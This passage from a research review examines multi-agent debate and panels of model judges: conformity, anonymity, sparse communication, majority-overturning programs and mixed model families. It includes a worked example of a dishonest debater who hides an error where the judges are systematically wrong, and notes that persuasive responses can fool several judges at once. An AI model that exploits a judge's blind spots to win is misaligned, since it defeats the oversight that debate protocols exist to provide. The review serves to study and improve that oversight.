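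Juries of different models also did worse than independent judges would have. The models read the same prompt and responses, and a response written to look good can fool several of them at once. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models check answers against a reference solution, then formed every possible panel of three from the five best judges. Voting improved accuracy by only 0.06%. The best single judge already agreed with the answer key 89.55% of the time, and the cases it got wrong were apparently hard for the others too.

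Confidence is a poor way to weight model judges' votes. In the panels of Claude Sonnet 4, judges were about ten points more confident in answers that matched their prompted belief, controlling for correctness. Being correct added only 3.5 points. A judge prompted with a false view was therefore more confident when it was wrong, so weighting votes by confidence would give its errors more weight.

### When judges talk to each other

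A jury could also discuss the debate before deciding. Carro and colleagues tested this with groups of two to four people, who chatted online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Reading the debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and after the discussion it was 62.2%. Few people changed their verdicts, and about as many moved towards the wrong answer as towards the right one. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 after the discussion, even though accuracy had not improved.

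Model judges changed their verdicts more often, mostly toward the majority view. In the main experiment, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and each gave a verdict. They then exchanged views over three rounds, all writing at once. A two-to-one majority held the true view in half of the panels and the false view in the other half.

| Rule | Minority judges who switched | Majority judges who switched |
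|---|---|---|
| Judges may disagree at the end | 25.1% | 8.2% |
| Judges must reach consensus | 53.8% | 5.1% |

Both differences between minority and majority judges are highly significant. There was no self-reflection control, so some minority judges might have switched simply because they were asked again. Majority judges went through the same rounds and switched much less, so random changes probably don't explain most of the gap. But agreement from peers may have kept some majority judges from reconsidering their answers.

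Despite this much conformity, average accuracy barely changed, from 50.5% before the discussion to 50.0% after. The experimenters had given half of the panels a false majority, so conformity lowered accuracy in those panels about as much as it raised it in the others. Outside the experiment, the effect on accuracy would depend on how often the majority is right.

Requiring consensus lowered accuracy. After the debate, a majority of the judges' separate verdicts was right in 49.0% of panels, but the agreed verdict was right in only 44.0%, a statistically significant drop. Nearly all of the drop came from panels in which most judges had the true view, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. But about 16 panels (4.1% of the total) never agreed, and the experimenters counted these as wrong. Since 24 panels lost a correct verdict, failure to agree could explain up to two-thirds of the losses.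 Using the majority vote when judges couldn't agree might have avoided those losses.

Conformity would be more worrying if it favoured wrong answers. Carro and colleagues compared how often minority judges who held the right answer gave it up with how often minority judges who held the wrong answer adopted the right one. The judges on the mixed panels came from five models.

| Panel | True view: gave up the right answer | False view: adopted the right answer |
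|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of one model, correct minorities yielded more often than mistaken ones. The evidence is too weak to conclude that wrong positions are more persuasive in such panels, a possibility Carro and colleagues raise. If true, it would challenge Irving and colleagues' premise that lies are harder to defend than to refute. In the three-judge panels of one model, the difference could be due to chance, and the opposite pattern in mixed panels is statistically significant only with seven judges. Carro and colleagues also note that judges with the false view may have committed to their prompts more strongly than those with the true view.

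Other experiments give little reason to let model judges confer. In the *SLMJURY* tests, Laddha and colleagues had three judges criticise one another's verdicts and revise them for up to five rounds. This lowered accuracy in every configuration they tried.

Yang and colleagues found large gains when they paired a weak judge with a strong one. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together improved by 24.3 points between the first round and the last, reaching 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the weaker judge may simply have adopted the stronger one's verdicts. Some of the gain could also come from verdicts that became readable only after the first round, because the software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for option A. It did not log how often this happened.

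### Would a more varied jury help?

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue for diverse juries on theoretical grounds. As Carro and colleagues describe it, a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and a jury whose members have different weaknesses may reduce that risk.

In the prime-counting debate, Alice counted one prime too many and lost because the judge could see that 57 is not prime. If the judge always mistook 57 for a prime and Alice knew this, she could deliberately include 57 in her count, and Bob's objection would fail however clear it was. A judge who is wrong about only 2% of numbers may therefore reach the wrong verdict in every debate where Alice can choose where to hide her error.

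Two more judges with the same weakness would change nothing, because all three would accept 57. But if each judge was wrong about a different, randomly scattered 2% of numbers, a majority would be wrong about only

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%

of them. Alice would have far fewer places to hide an error. In a count up to a billion, however, even 0.12% leaves more than a million numbers, so a diverse jury makes the attack harder without ruling it out. Diversity also helps only if the judges' weaknesses really do differ, and the correlations among mixed juries suggest that they partly overlap.

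The first evidence on juries that discuss a debate comes from Carro and colleagues' mixed panels. With seven mixed judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, a significant gain. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. The 8.9-point difference between these changes is significant. With three judges, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably improve the final accuracy of either kind of panel.

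The gain may not come from diversity itself. The mixed judges had different demographic personas as well as different underlying models, and the experiment did not separate the two. The mixed panels also included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which had corrected themselves more than Claude Sonnet 4 did when each judged alone. Seven copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro might have improved too. Comparing the mixed panels with single-model panels of each judge would show how much the mixture adds.

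Mixing people with models did not produce a clear benefit either. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two models, one prompted with the true view and one with the false view. People's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. The accuracy of the models with the true view fell from 98.8% after reading the debate to 88.4% after the discussion.

All of these debaters defended fixed statements, so none could search, as Alice did with 57, for a claim that its judges would get wrong. The experiments measure how juries perform on ordinary disputes, not how they perform against a debater that has learned their weaknesses. Carro and colleagues also did not test mixed panels that vote without talking, so we cannot tell from their results whether the mixed judges needed the discussion.

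## Which changes to the protocol help, and what do they cost?

A prompt that makes agents more stubborn makes them more likely to keep their wrong answers as well as their correct ones. When Hao and colleagues encouraged independence, the agents made fewer switches of every kind, including from wrong answers to correct ones.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, puts this trade-off into a formula. Let *p* be the share of agents that are right. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Average accuracy then changes by

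(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*,

which is positive only if *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If a wrong agent has a 20% chance of switching to the right answer in each round (*a* = 0.20), and a right agent has a 5% chance of switching to a wrong one (*b* = 0.05), debate helps groups that are less than 80% right and harms groups above that threshold. A group that is 70% right gains 2.5 percentage points in the next round, and a group that is 90% right loses 2.5. If a prompt makes agents twice as resistant to everything they read, both probabilities halve. The threshold stays at 80%, but the gain and the loss shrink to 1.25 points, so the prompt makes harmful debates less harmful and useful ones less useful. To raise the threshold, a change has to reduce bad influence by a larger proportion than good influence.

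Debate also has to improve accuracy enough to justify the tokens it uses. Suppose six agents debate for three rounds, each reads all five peers' answers, and an answer is as long as the prompt that asks for it. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's accounting, the debate uses as many tokens as 48 separate answers, so a fair comparison would be with a vote among 48 answers. Many researchers compare debate with a single answer instead. In an audit of nine studies, 123 comparisons favoured the multi-agent system over a single answer, but 53 of these advantages disappeared against a baseline that used several answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their experiment with a larger model of 32 billion parameters, debate used 3.1 times as many tokens as self-correction and was 4.4 points less accurate.

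### Hiding who said what

An agent's prompt normally labels each earlier answer as its own or a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li removed these labels in *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025). Five copies of a model first answered alone. Each then read its own answer and one peer's, in random order, under the headings "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", and answered again.

When Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with its peer on medical questions, it adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time with labels and 51% without them. With the labels hidden, wrong peers misled correct agents 64% less often, while correct peers corrected wrong agents only 15% less often.

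Even so, group accuracy stayed about the same on all four tests. The switching rates apply only when two agents disagree, and a few extra correct agents do not always change a vote. The same researchers' martingale theory also predicts no gain. In five cases that Choi and colleagues examined, a Llama agent kept its correct answer with labels but changed it without them. In four of these, the agent had weighed the anonymous answers equally and settled on the wrong one.

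Hiding agents' names does not hide how many of them gave the same answer. Hu and Qu's experiments with unattributed claims suggest that an agent that reads the same answer four times may still follow it. Anonymity could also hide real expertise. It made agents a third less likely to adopt the answer of a peer with a doctor's role, which did no harm here because the "doctor" was no more accurate than a general assistant.

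Making the debate anonymous needs no extra computation. But Choi and colleagues compared its accuracy only with that of the same debate with labels, so we don't know whether an anonymous debate is more accurate than a vote that uses the same amount of computation.

### Fewer links and fewer rounds

Letting each agent read fewer peers' responses can also reduce majority pressure. In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) arranged six agents in a ring, so that each read only its two neighbours' latest responses. They also tested preference labelling, in which agents choose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses and are scored against people's choices.

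| Task and model | Separate answers and a vote | Debate, reading five peers | Debate, reading two peers | Input tokens saved by reading two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 64.0% | 66.0% | 41.5% |
| Grade-school maths, GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 43.6% |
| Helpfulness labels, Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 65.5% | 66.6% | 53.5% |
| Harmlessness labels, Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 60.7% | 61.7% | 52.2% |

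The token savings are much clearer than the gains in accuracy, which are small for samples of 100 to 500 questions. Li and colleagues measured the savings relative to the full debate and gave no token count for the vote, so the table does not show that debate is more accurate than the vote when both use the same number of tokens.

To find out why fewer links might help, researchers varied how many solutions an agent read on three mathematics problems. Reading more solutions helped when most were correct, but made the agent much less likely to answer correctly when most were wrong. Agents linked in a ring also took longer to agree, which leaves more time to correct a wrong majority but delays the spread of a good answer.

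More elaborate ways of choosing peers have added little accuracy. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight copies of GPT-4o mini debate for 14 rounds, with each agent reading two peers. Average accuracy over five tests was 76.3% with a fixed ring, 76.9% with new random peers each round, and 76.3% with links learned from practice questions. Stopping the random version after the third round raised accuracy to 77.3% and cut token use by 78%.

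Early stopping also worked with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, whose accuracy on hard science questions was 58.7% after three rounds and 54.7% after fourteen. But stopping early lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by almost five points. Wang and colleagues compared debates only with other debates, so their results show how to run a debate with less compute but not whether holding one is worthwhile.

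Short debates also avoid a technical failure that researchers can mistake for bad reasoning. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) found that long transcripts left some models no room to write, so they returned empty answers that counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate was 1.8 points behind a vote, but giving those models more room closed almost the whole gap.

### When to overturn a majority

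Instead of changing the discussion, a program could change how the group counts its votes. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, trained a program to overturn some two-to-one votes:

1. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer separately, debate for two rounds and vote.
2. If one agent disagrees with the other two, the program describes the debate with 22 measurements. Some record behaviour, such as whether the lone agent kept its answer throughout and how often agents endorsed each side. GPT-4o supplies eight of them by assessing the arguments without seeing the correct answer.
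3. A statistical model, trained on debates with known answers, estimates the probability that the lone agent is right.
4. If the estimate is above a threshold, the lone agent's answer replaces the majority's.

In the chest of gems problem, suppose two agents answer 560, one of them having switched to that answer without giving a reason. The third answers 595 in every round and points out that the 35 applies only to the rubies. The third agent has been consistent, added new information and found an error, while one agent in the majority merely followed. If the program estimates the probability at 0.8, above its 0.60 threshold for grade-school mathematics, it correctly changes the group's answer to 595.

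Suppose the question is what happens to the water level in a glass when a floating ice cube melts. Two agents briefly and correctly answer that it stays the same. The third insists that it rises, accuses the others of forgetting the ice above the surface, and adds a new argument each round. If the accusation sways GPT-4o, the measurements may look the same as they did for the gems. An estimate of 0.8 also exceeds the 0.76 threshold for science questions, so the program would replace the right answer with a wrong one.

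In the experiment, 686 of 1,754 questions produced a two-to-one vote, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them.

| Rule for split votes | Wrong majorities corrected | Mistaken reversals | Change in accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

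Overturning majorities improves accuracy only if the lone agent is right in more than half of the overturned cases. When GPT-4o chose which majorities to overturn, the lone agent was right in 43% of cases. That was better than the 26% expected from choosing split votes at random, but still too low. Minority Sentinel reached 81% by overturning few majorities, but this left 136 correct lone agents outvoted.

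In six of the nine mistaken reversals, the lone agent was GPT-4o mini, whose prompt told it to resist conformity. The sample is small, and that agent may have been alone more often. Still, an agent told to resist conformity will keep its answer whether it is right or wrong, so its persistence is weaker evidence that it is right.

The gain of 1.7 points is probably too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test using the same predictions they then used to measure success. With the best single threshold, the gain was 1.1 points. Eleven of the 39 corrections came from the grade-school mathematics test, and the figures for that test look odd because the three models split on 76 of 137 problems and their vote was right only 70.8% of the time, while Wang and colleagues' groups of GPT-4o mini scored about 90% on problems from the same benchmark.

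The program needs extra calls to GPT-4o for the assessments, and without them the gain is 1.4 points. He and colleagues compared the program with a vote taken after the same debate, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the debate itself does better than a vote among separate answers of equal cost.

### Debaters from different model families

None of these changes helps when all the agents start with the same mistake. This should happen less often if the agents use models from different companies.

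Ferreira and colleagues ran one of the fairest tests of this idea. They formed teams from 19 small open models and had them debate for three rounds. For each team, they also took a vote among the same number of separate answers from the same models in the same proportions.

| Team | Debate | Vote among separate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Two models, with two copies of the stronger | 83.0% | 85.7% |
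| Two models, with two copies of the weaker | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| Four models, with two copies of the strongest | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| Four models, with two copies of the weakest | 90.5% | 90.0% |

The one-point loss for teams of three is statistically significant, and a second set of questions gave almost the same result. Debate also had the advantage of more computation, using 3.4 times as many tokens as the same number of separate answers in the tests with copies of a single model.

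In a smaller test, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. Some teams of weaker models also beat their best member by more than ten points. But a vote among their separate answers beat that member by even more, so most of the benefit came from having different models rather than from debate.

Giving copies of one model different personalities is a poor substitute. In the same experiments, three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.3 points on the three tests with room for improvement, and more varied personas recovered only part of the loss. The loss was smaller for more capable models, so it may matter less for the leading ones.

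### Delaying agreement

A group that agrees too early may never examine the objection that would have changed its answer. Blind writing delays the first contact between agents, but it did not reliably improve the final proposals in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Another approach is to tell one agent to challenge the leading answer.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people assigned to play devil's advocate argued weakly for views they did not hold. A language model may argue for such views more easily, but its arguments may still be false. On the hidden-profile tasks, an assigned dissenter helped GPT-4.1 but badly hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with the same group without a dissenter. A vote among agents that never shared their facts would have been no use on these tasks. Turning an existing member into the dissenter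 adds little computation, while adding a new member requires a full set of extra turns.

A program can also count answers from the whole discussion, so that early disagreement still affects the result. *Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combined this with a prompt that warned of malicious agents and told each agent not to treat majority opinion as evidence. Each first answer gets 20 points. In the next round, an agent that keeps its answer adds 10 points to it, while an agent that switches takes 12.5 points from its old answer and adds 15 to the new one. Later rounds count for less.

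Suppose three agents start with A and one with B, and then one moves from A to B. The final vote is tied, but the scores are

A: 60 − 12.5 + 20 = 67.5
B: 20 + 15 + 10 = 45,

so A wins.

The experimenters tested the prompt and the scoring separately. These are the average accuracies after one round of debate:

| | Vote on final answers | Score for the whole discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 54.1% | 61.4% |
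| Prompt to resist the majority | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Most of the gain came from the scoring, which takes almost no extra compute. But with four agents and two candidate answers, the score after one round nearly always gives the same winner as the final vote unless that vote is tied. Much of the gain may therefore come from better tie-breaking. Cui and colleagues compared their method with a vote after the same debate, using at most 80 questions per benchmark. A vote among answers generated separately, with the same total compute, would be a harder test.

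The prompt to resist also caused some agents to reject good answers. In one task, agents had to decode "HQFUBSWHG ZRUG" by moving each letter back three places. With the ordinary prompt, an agent accepted its peers' correct answer, "ENCRYPTED WORD". With the prompt to resist, an agent rejected the correct decoding of the second word and ended up with "ENCRYPTED ENCRYPTED". Xu and colleagues avoided some of this damage by making only the strong agent less agreeable, but a supervisor has to know which agent is the strong one.

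### Tests with a weaker judge

The experiments on anonymity, sparse links, Minority Sentinel and whole-discussion scoring measured the accuracy of the group's own answer. So did Ferreira and colleagues' experiments with mixed teams and the hidden-profile experiments with assigned dissenters. None measured whether a weaker judge could use the debate to catch a stronger model's mistakes.

Preference labelling comes closest to oversight, because developers can use the labels to train other models. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, the debaters supplied the labels and no weaker supervisor checked them. GPT-4o was a judge in He and colleagues' comparison, but it was not clearly weaker than the three debaters. In the experiments on cooperation, debaters from different model families argued before weaker judges, but we would need a comparison with two copies of one model to know what mixing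 families added.

Researchers have tested other changes with weaker judges, including word limits for critics, averaging over several critiques, and panels of diverse judges. These changes address persuasion and judging errors more than conformity between debaters.

Minority Sentinel would be especially hard to use for oversight because it learns from debates with known answers. A supervisor might have such answers only for questions easier than the ones that need supervision. He et al. list how to set its threshold without labelled examples as an open problem, and the thresholds they used ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across six tests.
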